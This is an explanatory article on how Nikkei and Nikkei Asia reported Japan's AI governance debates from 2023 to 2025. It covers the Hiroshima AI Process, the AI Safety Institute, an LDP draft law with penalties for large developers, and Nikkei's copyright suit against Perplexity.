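# Nikkei and Nikkei Asia reporting on Japanese AI governance, 2023 to 2025

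## The two publications and the choice Japan faced over AI rules

Nikkei (Nihon Keizai Shimbun) is Japan's leading business daily, and Nikkei Asia is an English-language publication from the same company, Nikkei Inc. Between 2023 and 2025, both reported on the Japanese government as it decided, in stages, whether to rely on voluntary guidelines for AI safety or impose legal duties and punish companies that broke them. In those years, Japan led the G7 talks on generative AI known as the Hiroshima AI Process, opened an institute to develop methods of testing AI systems, and considered a binding law for the most powerful models. In May 2025, it passed the AI Promotion Act, which carries no penalties. News agencies relayed some of Nikkei's reports to readers outside Japan.

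### A business daily and its English-language sister

Nikkei dates from 1876. PRI's *Nikkei Inc*, a company profile for a 2023 conference of the Principles for Responsible Investment network, reports about 2.5 million paid subscribers in Japan. The online edition alone passed one million in 2024, according to FCCJ's *Akito Tanaka, Editor-in-Chief, Nikkei Asia/ Editorial Writer, Nikkei* (2026), an interview by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Tanaka attributes the paper's digital growth to demand for timely business news and for its exclusives.

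The English publication is much younger. According to Nikkei's chronology, the company launched the Nikkei Asian Review as a weekly magazine in 2011 and added an online edition in 2013. It took the name Nikkei Asia in 2020. Tanaka explains the difference with the example of a crisis in the Middle East. A Japanese newspaper will naturally look at the effect on Japan, while Nikkei Asia's reporters look at businesses, supply chains and people across Asia. For AI rules, this would mean that the daily writes mainly for people who will have to work under them, and Nikkei Asia for outsiders who want to know where Japan stands. But Nikkei Asia also carries translations of Nikkei reports, so when the two agree on a fact, both may be relying on the same reporting.

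Both publications keep much of their work behind a paywall, and many readers abroad read it elsewhere. Nikkei Asia exchanges selected articles with the Financial Times, which Nikkei Inc. bought in 2015 for £844 million (Tanaka says the two newsrooms remain editorially independent). Other outlets republish Nikkei Asia articles under licence, including KrASIA, an English-language site that covers technology and business in Asia. A licensed copy gives readers the article itself rather than only the parts a news agency chose to relay.

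### Nikkei Inc.'s own stake in AI policy

Nikkei also took part in the debate. On 13 June 2023 it launched a generative AI consortium with a symposium in Tokyo on business uses of the technology and the rules it would need. Nikkei's *日経生成AIコンソーシアム始動* ("Nikkei generative AI consortium gets under way") reports 3,019 attendees, with 17.6 per cent from information and communications firms, 15.6 per cent from manufacturers and 3.3 per cent from the public service. Google Cloud's head in Japan and a partner at the consultancy PwC gave company talks. The consortium planned further meetings from July, with reports in the newspaper, and aimed to publish proposals in spring 2024 on the course Japan should take.

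Several people involved were also making policy. Yutaka Matsuo, one of the consortium's two advisers, was a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council. The other adviser, the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe, had helped with an AI white paper for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Akihisa Shiozaki, secretary-general of the LDP's AI project team, gave an address. Nikkei's digital policy editor moderated the panel on rules.

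The headline over the account urges companies to hurry up and use AI. N Brand Studio, the company's branded-content arm, produced the pages, so the headline is weak evidence of the newsroom's views. Not everyone on stage shared the enthusiasm. Ichiro Sato of the National Institute of Informatics warned of copyright infringement and fake information, and argued that if regulation was unavoidable, Japan should lead the discussion of it.

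Two years later, on 26 August 2025, Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun, a general daily, announced a joint suit in the Tokyo District Court against Perplexity, an American company whose search service answers questions with AI-written summaries of web pages. The publishers want an injunction and ¥2.2 billion (about $15 million) each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). They say that Perplexity copied and stored their articles even though their sites had a robots.txt file, the standard way to list pages that automated crawlers should not visit. They also allege that Perplexity broke unfair-competition law by giving inaccurate answers that cited the two papers as sources.

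Nikkei accused Perplexity of "free riding" on its journalists' work, in a statement quoted in Nolan's *Perplexity, the $18 billion AI ‘answer machine,’ wants to play nice* (2025). Perplexity says it respects robots.txt. It was still disputing the claims in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists the suit as ongoing.

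One provision of Japanese law relevant to the suit is unusually generous to AI developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which dates from a 2018 amendment, lets anyone use protected works for "information analysis", including AI training, without permission. The lawyers Ota and Sasaki (2025), in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*, compare it with the equivalents in Britain, the EU and Singapore, which, unlike Japan's, all require lawful access to the material. On their reading, Japan's exception covers even the analysis of articles obtained by getting round a paywall, and the material in this suit includes articles that Nikkei reserves for paying subscribers. As a publisher, Nikkei stands to gain if courts or lawmakers narrow the exception. So far the government has preferred a milder measure. National Diet Library's *知的財産戦略本部、生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードを公表* (2026) describes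 the principles on transparency and rights protection that the government's intellectual property headquarters issued for generative AI companies in August 2026.

The group also sells to AI companies. In April 2024 the Financial Times licensed its journalism for use in ChatGPT, as described in OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). The deal does not cover Nikkei's other brands, according to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI*.

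These interests conflict. A company that runs a forum for business adoption has a reason to present light rules favourably and to stay on good terms with the officials and executives it invites, though those contacts could also make its reporters better informed. A company that depends on selling articles has a reason to want firmer rules, at least on copyright. Any of this could affect which experts Nikkei quotes, how much space it gives to costs and risks, or which parts of a bill it puts first, but none of it is evidence that the coverage was slanted. Nikkei filed the suit three months after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, too late to influence reporting on the bill, although the commercial interest behind the suit is older. Comparing Nikkei's copyright coverage with that of rival papers would not settle whether it was slanted, since the Asahi is a co-plaintiff and the Yomiuri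 Shimbun had filed its own suit against Perplexity earlier that month.

### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law means guidelines, principles and codes that organisations are asked to follow, with no legal penalty if they do not. Binding rules, or hard law, are legal duties backed by sanctions such as fines.

Suppose a company tests a large AI model a month before release and finds it can guide an unskilled user through an attack on a water plant's control system. Under a voluntary code such as the one the G7 published in October 2023, the company should reduce the risk before release, be open about the model's limits, and share what it learns about incidents with governments and other developers. If it releases the model unchanged, no regulator can fine it for ignoring the code. Ordinary law still applies, so victims of an attack might sue.

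The company may still have reasons to comply. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) lists the consequences that Japanese firms expect if they ignore a government guideline: a damaged reputation, the loss of official support and stricter regulation later. Large companies also sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines, which makes it awkward for them to disregard them. Yoshinaga, a law and policy scholar at Keio University, offers this as an account of how Japanese business works and gives no compliance figures.

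The same company would also find its uses of AI sorted by risk under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots and some other systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most remaining uses carry few duties or none. General-purpose models, on which many products are built, have their own chapter, with extra duties for the most capable. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

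A developer in the top group must test its model, assess and mitigate serious risks, and protect it against theft and tampering. If serious harm does occur, it must report the incident to the authorities. For the water-plant case this means that the company has to deal with the risk whether it wants to or not. The European Commission can demand its documents, order it to fix the model, or restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It can also impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €10 billion the ceiling is €300 million. (Banned uses carry a higher ceiling, 7 per cent.)

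The engineering work is much the same under the code and the Act, but the code leaves the company to judge whether its fix is good enough, while the Act lets the Commission overrule that judgment.

Japan prefers soft law but still has binding rules that apply to AI. As Yoshinaga points out, the country amends existing laws sector by sector: high-speed algorithmic traders must register and manage their risks, and the Road Traffic Act sets conditions for highly automated driving. In 2023 it had no binding law for AI as such. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious actors ignore them. It judges that soft law works for unintentional risks, mainly at large firms. The developer in the example is a large firm, which makes it a favourable case for a voluntary code.

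### Where the EU, the United States and Japan stood in early 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the European Parliament and EU member states were still negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 as a binding law with fines. They now had to account for general-purpose models, for which the original draft had no separate rules. The United States had no comparable federal bill close to passage. Its main instrument was a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023.

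Japan had for years been much closer to the American position. As G7 host in 2016, it proposed eight non-binding principles for AI research and development, including transparency, safety and controllability. Sanae Takaichi, then a minister and later prime minister, put them forward. Japan issued guidelines for developers in 2017, followed in 2019 by government-wide "human-centric" principles and guidelines for AI users. The OECD's 2019 AI principles drew on the 2016 list. In early 2022 the economy ministry added guidance that turned the principles into steps for company risk management. According to a CSIS paper, this guidance confirmed the soft-law approach, and Japan's 2022 national AI strategy contained far less on governance than comparable strategies elsewhere.

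Yoshinaga gives the official reasons Japan settled on guidelines: AI could relieve the labour shortage of an ageing country, legislation moves more slowly than the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. CSIS puts more weight on attitudes, arguing that Japanese people are less anxious than Westerners about future AI, so there is little demand for strict controls in advance. It adds that such controls are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system. The cultural argument is difficult to test, but it had supporters inside the government. At Nikkei's symposium, Yoichi Iida, a negotiator for the communications ministry, said his impression was that Europe saw AI as something to control while Japan saw it as something to live with, and he thought this was partly an advantage for Japan.

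Sanbe, on the same panel, also started from business advantage but reached a different conclusion. He argued that Japanese companies that export, invest and buy firms abroad need laws at home that resemble American and European ones, so Japan should avoid both having no law and having a rigid one. This advice was hard to follow while the American and European models were so far apart. CSIS describes a similar constraint on the Japanese state, which has neither the market power to set standards as the United States does nor the EU's ability to spread its rules worldwide. Japan has therefore worked for interoperability, meaning agreement on core principles that lets companies operate under different national systems.

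### The bodies that make AI policy in Tokyo

Five bodies recur in the coverage.

| Body | What it is | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Coordinating office that serves the prime minister and cabinet | Prepares strategy for the whole government |
| AI Strategy Council | Panel of experts under the Cabinet Office, at work since 11 May 2023 | Advises on policy and sets tasks for the ministries |
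| Communications ministry | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Wrote the early AI principles; negotiates abroad |
| Economy ministry | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Promotes industry; turns principles into guidance for companies |
| LDP project team | Policy group inside the ruling party, formed on 3 February 2023 | Drafts proposals, including ideas for legislation |

The Cabinet Office formally leads, but according to CSIS only the two ministries have expertise in AI, and even theirs is limited, so the Cabinet Office relies on staff who come from them on short transfers. The AI Strategy Council brought in outside knowledge and worked fast. *生成AIの産業における可能性*, a presentation by its chairman, Matsuo, dates the council's first summary of the issues to 26 May 2023, fifteen days after it began its discussions. The summary put more emphasis on the risks of generative AI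 than earlier strategies had, but kept voluntary effort by companies as the immediate aim. In June the council told the two ministries to merge their separate guidelines into one updated set.

The LDP project team, chaired by member of parliament Masaaki Taira, started work three months before the council did. Its papers, unlike the council's, are party proposals, which the cabinet can adopt, alter or ignore. They still matter because the cabinet needs the party's votes to pass a bill. A report that "Japan" is planning a law may therefore be based on a party draft, a council discussion or a cabinet decision, and only a cabinet decision commits the government.

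## 2023: reporting the Hiroshima AI Process

### The ministers' meeting in Takasaki

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. KrASIA's *G-7 ministers agree to 'five principles' for assessing AI risks* is a licensed copy of Nikkei Asia's report on the first day. The report came out before the ministers' closing statement, so much of it is a preview.

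The main news was a plan for international standards to assess the risks of generative AI. Assessors would check, for example, whether a system had learned from unbiased data, or whether it discriminated by race or location when a company used it to hire staff. Nikkei Asia expected the standards to require developers to store their training data. The statement would also call for human supervision, privacy protection and defences against cyberattacks. The five principles in the headline are the rule of law, due process, democracy, human rights and using opportunities for innovation. They are too general for a company to act on.

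Nikkei Asia explained the G7's preference for standards over regulation by writing that "regulating every use would inhibit the progress of the technology". It did not attribute this claim, so readers cannot tell whether the reasoning was the G7's or the reporter's. Even the EU, the strongest supporter of regulation in the group, was not proposing to regulate every use. The same article later describes the EU's draft as setting conditions for high-risk applications.

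The article presents the EU as the leader on regulation. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told Nikkei that the Commission intended to have rules for services like ChatGPT in place by December. That was optimistic, as the AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024. The article groups the United States and Japan as countries that had so far sought flexible guidelines, although it says the spread of ChatGPT had led "some", whom it does not identify, to suggest a need for hard regulation. It also reports that the US Commerce Department was inviting ideas for an AI auditing system and that Japan would set up its AI Strategy Council in May. Grouping the two countries was conventional. *G7 countries agree to artificial intelligence code of conduct for companies*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post that October, also contrasts the EU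 with a more hands-off Japan and United States.

Nikkei Asia treated differing national rules as a commercial concern. It reported that the G7 would coordinate so that regulations did not become "disjointed and chill investment in AI development". The article also mentions bias, misinformation and copyright infringement as harms. But it gives the views of only three people, Vestager and two Japanese ministers, all of whom held public office. It includes no comment from developers, researchers or anyone a biased hiring system might turn down.

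The ministers' declaration of 30 April was more modest than the plan for "uniform standards" that Nikkei Asia had described in its preview. According to a communications ministry briefing from December 2023, the declaration stressed interoperability between frameworks that differ from country to country. Under uniform standards, a hiring tool would face the same assessment in Tokyo and Paris, whereas under interoperable ones Japan and France could keep their own assessments and try to make them compatible. The ministers also decided to create a G7 forum on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. The first-day report came too early to include the forum.

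### From the summit to the December framework

The G7 leaders confirmed the plan at their Hiroshima summit. In their communiqué of 20 May, excerpted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they told ministers to establish the process through a working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). They asked for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year" but did not require the discussions to produce rules. A presentation by Japan AISI (2025), the government's AI Safety Institute, lists the suggested topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that the EU moved closer to passing its AI law in the same month as the agreement.

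In September the ministers planned one text for developers and another, due by the end of the year, for everyone involved with AI. By 19 October the negotiators had drafted 11 items for developers, the Yomiuri Shimbun reported in *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (Asia News Network, 2023). The leaders published the guiding principles and the code of conduct on 30 October. On 1 December the ministers combined these with other work in a four-part Comprehensive Policy Framework.

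| Part | Date in 2023 | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OECD report | Welcomed 7 September | Risks and opportunities of generative AI |
| Guiding principles | 30 October; extended 1 December | 11 principles for developers, then 12 for all AI actors |
| Code of conduct | 30 October | More detailed actions for developers under the first 11 principles |
| Joint projects | 1 December | Work on labelling AI content and countering disinformation, among other things |

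"All AI actors" covers those who design, develop, deploy, provide or use advanced systems, so it includes both a bank that puts a chatbot on its website and the customer who uses it. The G7 ministers' statement (2023) acknowledges that some of the first 11 principles can apply only to developers, and says that the others should apply in proportion to a system's risks and an actor's role. Under the new twelfth principle, on responsible use, people and organisations, including users of open-source models, should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, including on how AI can spread disinformation. They should also share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

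### What developers should do under the code

The code covers the whole life of a model. Before release, a developer should test it, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. *The G7 AI Guidelines*, a commentary by the research and advisory firm Forrester, notes that the G7 prioritized some risks, including chemical, radiological and nuclear ones and threats to democratic values. These differ greatly from the biased hiring tools discussed at Takasaki. The developer should also protect the model against cyberattacks and insider threats.

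After release, the developer should watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, possibly by paying them a bounty. It should publish the model's capabilities, limits and unsuitable uses, along with its own policy for managing risk. It should share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers. Where technically feasible, it should mark AI-generated content, for instance with a watermark. It should protect personal data and intellectual property. It should also give priority to safety research, build AI for problems such as climate change and health, and support international technical standards, though these three items are harder to check.

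The code does not say exactly which models it covers. *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*, a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, points out that the code has no conclusive definition of an "advanced AI system". CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* suggests that the wording is loose to leave room for future advances. That is sensible, but loose wording lets a company decide for itself whether its model is advanced enough, whereas the EU AI Act has a computing threshold.

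In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders only "call on" developers to commit to the code, which carries no penalties. It could still have legal effect if others choose to use it, and CSIS describes several ways this could happen. A customer could write the code into a contract, making a violation a breach of contract. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless could measure the developer's conduct against the code, and a government could include it in a new law.

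Forrester called the texts "short on detail and substance" in its headline. It saw them as only an incremental addition to the OECD's existing principles and thought their success would depend on the details of how organisations were to meet the goals, the timetable, and the texts' influence on the OECD and the United Nations. Forrester published this around the time of the release and said it was too early for a verdict.

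### Nikkei Asia and the Yomiuri on the December agreement

Mayumi Hirosawa covered the ministers' agreement for Nikkei Asia on 1 December. Best of AI, an aggregator, summarised the article under the same headline, *G7 agrees on first comprehensive guidelines for generative AI* (2023). The summary describes the agreement as the world's first of its kind and the code of conduct as voluntary. It also includes the unattributed claim that the move "is seen as an attempt to set a de facto international standard".

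Part of this follows the official line in the ministers' statement, which calls the outcome the first international framework of guiding principles and a code of conduct for the effects of advanced AI. The "de facto standard" does not. The ministers wrote that they wanted to spread safe and trustworthy AI around the world and win over more governments, but they also recognised that G7 members might use different approaches and policy tools to do this.

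The Yomiuri covered the same meeting in Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023). It, too, treated the agreement as a first and as a success for Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, who had proposed the process. It focused mainly on false information. In a Japanese government survey of the G7 countries, "false information and manipulation of public opinion" was the top concern about generative AI, and elections were due in 2024 in Taiwan, the United States and the EU. The Yomiuri concluded that the members "must take urgent steps" to bring in rules at home because the agreement has no legal force, a point that does not appear in the summary of Hirosawa's article.

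Both papers went further than the text, in which the ministers said only that the principles could inform more detailed rules if governments chose to write them. The Yomiuri at least told readers what the agreement could not do by itself, which matters more to someone worried about fake election videos than whether the G7 hoped to set a standard. A summary is not enough to show that Hirosawa left this point out.

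### How far the code became a standard

A rule becomes a de facto standard when most of an industry follows it without being legally required to. The Hiroshima code would need broad adoption by the leading developers and some way for outsiders to see who complies.

The ministers had promised proposals for monitoring tools, and 14 months later, on 7 February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting scheme. Participating organisations describe how they carry out the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their reports online. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists the 17 organisations in the first batch of April 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, seven Japanese companies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Meta, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers were not among them. By 4 May 2026 the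 total had reached 25.

This covers the leading American laboratories fairly well and everyone else poorly. The organisations also write the reports about themselves, and in December 2025 the G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. The OECD began piloting a simpler version in March 2026. It has since published analyses of the new submissions, including *Governing agentic AI*, on how organisations control AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Another OECD post, *Bridging frameworks*, presents the scheme and the EU's instruments as complementary, which makes the scheme look more like a supplement to binding law than a substitute for it.

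Governments signed up faster than companies did. On 2 May 2024 Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. Nikkei Asia's report, republished by KrASIA as *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework*, said he pledged to take the lead in "formulating global regulations". "Regulations" was too strong a word for a group that countries join voluntarily to support the "spirit" of the process. GZERO's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* was more accurate in saying that "details are a bit lacking".

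By March 2026 the group had 66 members, plus 38 companies and other organisations in a supporting Partners' Community. Its second in-person meeting, held in Tokyo that month, drew 34 members, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Nine countries took part at ministerial level, and Japan was the only G7 country among them.

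The meeting produced an action plan for the year, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes as voluntary. Most of the items are workshops, training and websites. Some could be useful. Singapore and Japan will compare the code with the AI governance guide used in South-East Asia, and SaferAI, a European non-profit, will hold a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced systems. Other items describe what companies were already doing. Google cites its model cards, and Autodesk cites the AI transparency cards it has already published. No member government commits to making its developers follow the code.

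The code has had some influence on national policy, most clearly in Japan, where CSIS notes that the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 are in line with it. Its overall effect is harder to judge, because CSIS's study of the process finds that the code builds on and closely matches policies every G7 member already had. This overlap made the code easy to agree on, but it also makes a company's compliance poor evidence that the code changed its behavior. Anthropic, for instance, now reports through the OECD scheme on how it implements its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, but it first published that policy in September 2023, a month before the code.

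The line in Hirosawa's article fairly described what the G7 wanted, but it has not proved accurate as a forecast, except perhaps in the narrow sense that several leading laboratories now report in a common format. CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first reports in June 2025 but told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

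The safety of the most advanced AI was again on the agenda when the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026. The editor Akinai reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026) that the meeting produced a chair's statement and that a high-level expert group was one option for later.

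## February to May 2024: the AI Safety Institute and reports of a binding law

The Hiroshima AI Process produced a code under which developers should test their models before release. In December 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a public body, the AI Safety Institute, to work out how to run these tests. The government planned to open it in January, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, but it opened on 14 February. The next day, Nikkei reported that the ruling party wanted a law with penalties for the companies that build the largest models. On 1 May, Nikkei reported that the government was also considering such rules.

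### An institute that studies tests

The institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency that works on computer security and digital skills. No Nikkei or Nikkei Asia report on the opening is freely available, but the official record is fairly detailed. The economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) lists three provisional tasks: researching standards for evaluating AI safety, working on evaluation methods, and cooperating with similar institutes abroad.

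The Japanese institute can advise a developer on how to test a model, but it cannot demand access to the model or punish a developer that skips the tests. The British institute, which opened three months earlier, had no power to fine anyone either, but it was meant to evaluate advanced systems itself. The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a paper on the Japanese institute's plans, describes that British role and gives Japan's institute a narrower one. It also tells the institute to consult ministries in advance about its dealings with foreign counterparts, so that its positions match the government's. Ten ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies took part in this arrangement.

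The first director, Akiko Murakami, had been an AI researcher at IBM Japan and was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. In a talk at a technology fair that October, *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, Murakami (2024) describes holding the directorship alongside the insurance job. Holding both positions is easier to justify at a small advisory body than at a regulator.

The Cabinet Office paper set a tight timetable. The institute was to publish a Japanese translation of the American framework for managing AI risks by the end of March, and a comparison of that framework with Japan's guidelines for business by the end of May. A checklist for evaluating AI systems was due around July and a red-teaming procedure around August. The first part of the comparison came out early, in April. The translation was delayed until July, and the second part of the comparison, the checklist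 and the red-teaming procedure until September, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). These delays were modest for a new organisation with about 30 people, some of them part-time.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has stayed small. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) again gives a staff of about 30, as of March 2026, against about 60 at the American institute and 200 at the British one. A Cabinet Office comparison gives 31, including people who also hold posts elsewhere, and describes the Japanese institute's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American institutes. It lists ¥380 million from a supplementary budget for Japan and an initial £100 million, or about ¥20 billion, for Britain. The two sums cover different things, so the fiftyfold gap is only a rough guide.

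A draft of the government's first basic plan on AI called for doubling the institute's staff "immediately", as the Yomiuri reported in Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December 2025. The plan also calls for the institute to carry out technical evaluations of AI models, which would bring it closer to its British counterpart. Three months later the number of staff had not visibly changed. The Japan AI Safety Institute blames a shortage of AI specialists, in Japan and abroad, and limits on what it can offer recruits under civil-service conditions. It also says it is slow to act because it has so many parent organisations, each with its own rules for handling information.

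### The draft behind Nikkei's February report

Nikkei reported on 15 February 2024 that the LDP would propose that the government introduce a law on generative AI within 2024, according to *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, by Sugiyama and Komiya for Reuters. The party's project team would draft preliminary rules to deal with disinformation and the infringement of rights, "including penal regulations" for foundation model developers such as OpenAI.

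In the same month, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"; Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) outlined such rules in a proposed "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". Four lawyers and a professor at Hitotsubashi University wrote it as volunteers from the team's working group. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai's newsletter *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) calls it a "private proposal" submitted to the team. The party had not adopted it and the cabinet had not responded to it, so it was not government policy.

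Tonomura and colleagues use two scenarios to argue for a law. In the first, something goes wrong with a large American company's model. In normal times the company might voluntarily share information with the Japanese government, in the spirit of the Hiroshima process. In an emergency, however, it would deal first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it, so Japan would get less information and get it later. In the second scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers its model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the training data or security arrangements.

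The first scenario is the more persuasive argument for a Japanese law. A company with an office and large customers in Tokyo has something to lose by defying an order, whereas one that only puts a model online from abroad could ignore it. The comparison with other countries is weaker. Tonomura and colleagues present the United States as moving towards hard law but also note that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound federal agencies and set no direct duties or penalties for private companies.

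The proposed law would apply only to developers that the government designated based on the scale and purpose of their foundation models. According to Atsumi & Sakai, the draft was not meant to cover small models or start-ups. A bank that used ChatGPT to answer customers would have had no duties, but OpenAI probably would have. This is uncertain because the draft sets no threshold. It suggests the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data or general-purpose use as possible measures. It also leaves open whether companies would have to notify the government first, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

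A designated developer would have seven duties:

- test its AI for safety in especially high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the values a model has learned in training
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
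- publish what its AI can and cannot do
- promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

In 2023, leading developers had already promised the White House nearly everything the draft requires. The draft turns seven of their eight voluntary commitments into legal duties and drops the eighth, which was to build AI that helps with society's greatest problems. Where the American commitments called for ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks, the Japanese draft requires only a system for telling users that generative AI is in use.

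The law would state these duties in general terms, and companies or industry associations would write the detailed standards, such as how often to red-team a model. Lawyers call this co-regulation. Japan already used a version of it for large online platforms, which Tonomura and colleagues cite as a model. Co-regulation lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it gives the regulated companies a large say in how strict the rules are.

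Enforcement would start with regular reports from developers to the government or a third party, and the draft suggests the AI Safety Institute for the latter role. The government would review the reports, publish its findings and, in some cases, ask for corrections. If a developer breached its duties or had a serious incident, officials could demand more information and inspect its premises. Developers could also face financial and criminal penalties, but the draft is inconsistent about what would trigger them. One slide mentions failures to report and disobeyed orders, while the closing summary covers breaches of the duties more generally. The draft leaves the amounts to be decided later.

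In the water-plant case, the draft would have made the developer share what it knew about the risk, and the government could have pressed for a better fix, with penalties if the developer disobeyed an order. But as Atsumi & Sakai point out, the draft did not propose banning particular models or services outright, as the European rules do. It fell between the G7 code and the EU AI Act, and was closer to the Act than anything Japan had at the time.

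### The April white paper and the report of 1 May

The project team published its own AI white paper in April 2024. Unlike the volunteers' draft, this was a party document. It was also more cautious, and recommended that Japan rely mainly on soft law and keep binding rules to a minimum. The two positions are compatible, since a law for a handful of very large developers could count as a minimum, but the white paper was milder than the February story suggested.

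On 1 May, Nikkei reported that the government itself was considering rules for large AI developers. According to Allan's (2024) brief Bloomberg summary, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says*, the rules would apply to Japanese and foreign companies, could require them to report areas of risk, and might include fines. The government aimed to submit a bill in 2025. Allan noted that Nikkei reported this "without attribution".

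Because the report named no source, readers could not tell whether the plan came from a minister, from officials in one ministry or from someone in the LDP who wanted to push the cabinet to act. The likelihood of a bill depended partly on which it was. Officials in many countries also use unattributed stories to see how companies react before committing to a policy, though there is no evidence that this happened here.

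PYMNTS's *Japan Considers Regulation of AI Developers* (2024) summarises the report more fully, crediting Nikkei's English-language site. The AI Strategy Council would start discussing the advantages and disadvantages of a legal framework in May, focusing on the February draft. The LDP had not agreed on what "large scale" meant, or on whether the government should designate developers unilaterally. Some people in government were wary of giving up self-regulation, and companies such as Google warned that excessive rules could stifle innovation. The plan was to include the regulations in the government's economic and reform policies in June, ahead of the bill.

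The Yomiuri published its own account in The Japan News five days after Nikkei's, *Japan mulls regulating major AI developers amid growing concern over generative AI* (2024). It too reported that the government had begun to consider rules for major developers and that the LDP's proposals could form their basis. It gave more weight than Nikkei to opposition within the government, reporting that the council would take a "cautious consensus-building approach" because some in government opposed strict regulation. The Yomiuri named no officials either, so the two papers may have had the same sources.

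A Cabinet Office document for the council's discussions in May 2024 provides better confirmation. It has a section on developers whose AI has a large impact and carries high risk. Other sections cover companies that provide or use such AI, systems that criminals are likely to misuse, disinformation and intellectual property. The introduction argues that suitable guardrails help innovation. Nikkei was therefore right that rules for large developers were on the agenda, but this does not show that the council favoured fines.

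The day after Nikkei's report, Kishida launched the voluntary Friends Group at the OECD in Paris (Fortune, 2024). A government can promote voluntary rules abroad while considering binding ones at home, but someone who saw only one of these stories would have had a very different impression of Japan's policy from someone who saw only the other.

### How the two reports travelled

The February story changed more than the May one as other outlets repeated it. Sugiyama and Komiya kept two important qualifications, that the party was making a proposal to the government and that the rules would be preliminary. Their brief account did not mention the volunteers who wrote the draft, the designation of particular developers or the undecided penalties, and it does not show whether Nikkei had included these points.

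Digital Watch's *Japan joins global AI regulation race with comprehensive 2024 legislative push* then presented a party's proposal as a national campaign. The word "comprehensive" was also wrong, because the draft's duties applied only to designated developers. The business site Verdict went further and gave the goal as "implementation by the year 2024".

| Version | Who was acting | What was due in 2024 |
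|---|---|---|
| Tonomura and colleagues | Five volunteers from the LDP team's working group | Nothing fixed; the starting date was for later study |
| Sugiyama and Komiya | The LDP, in a proposal to the government | The government would introduce a law |
| Digital Watch | The LDP in the text, "Japan" in the headline | The LDP would present legislation |
| Verdict | The ruling party | The law would take effect |

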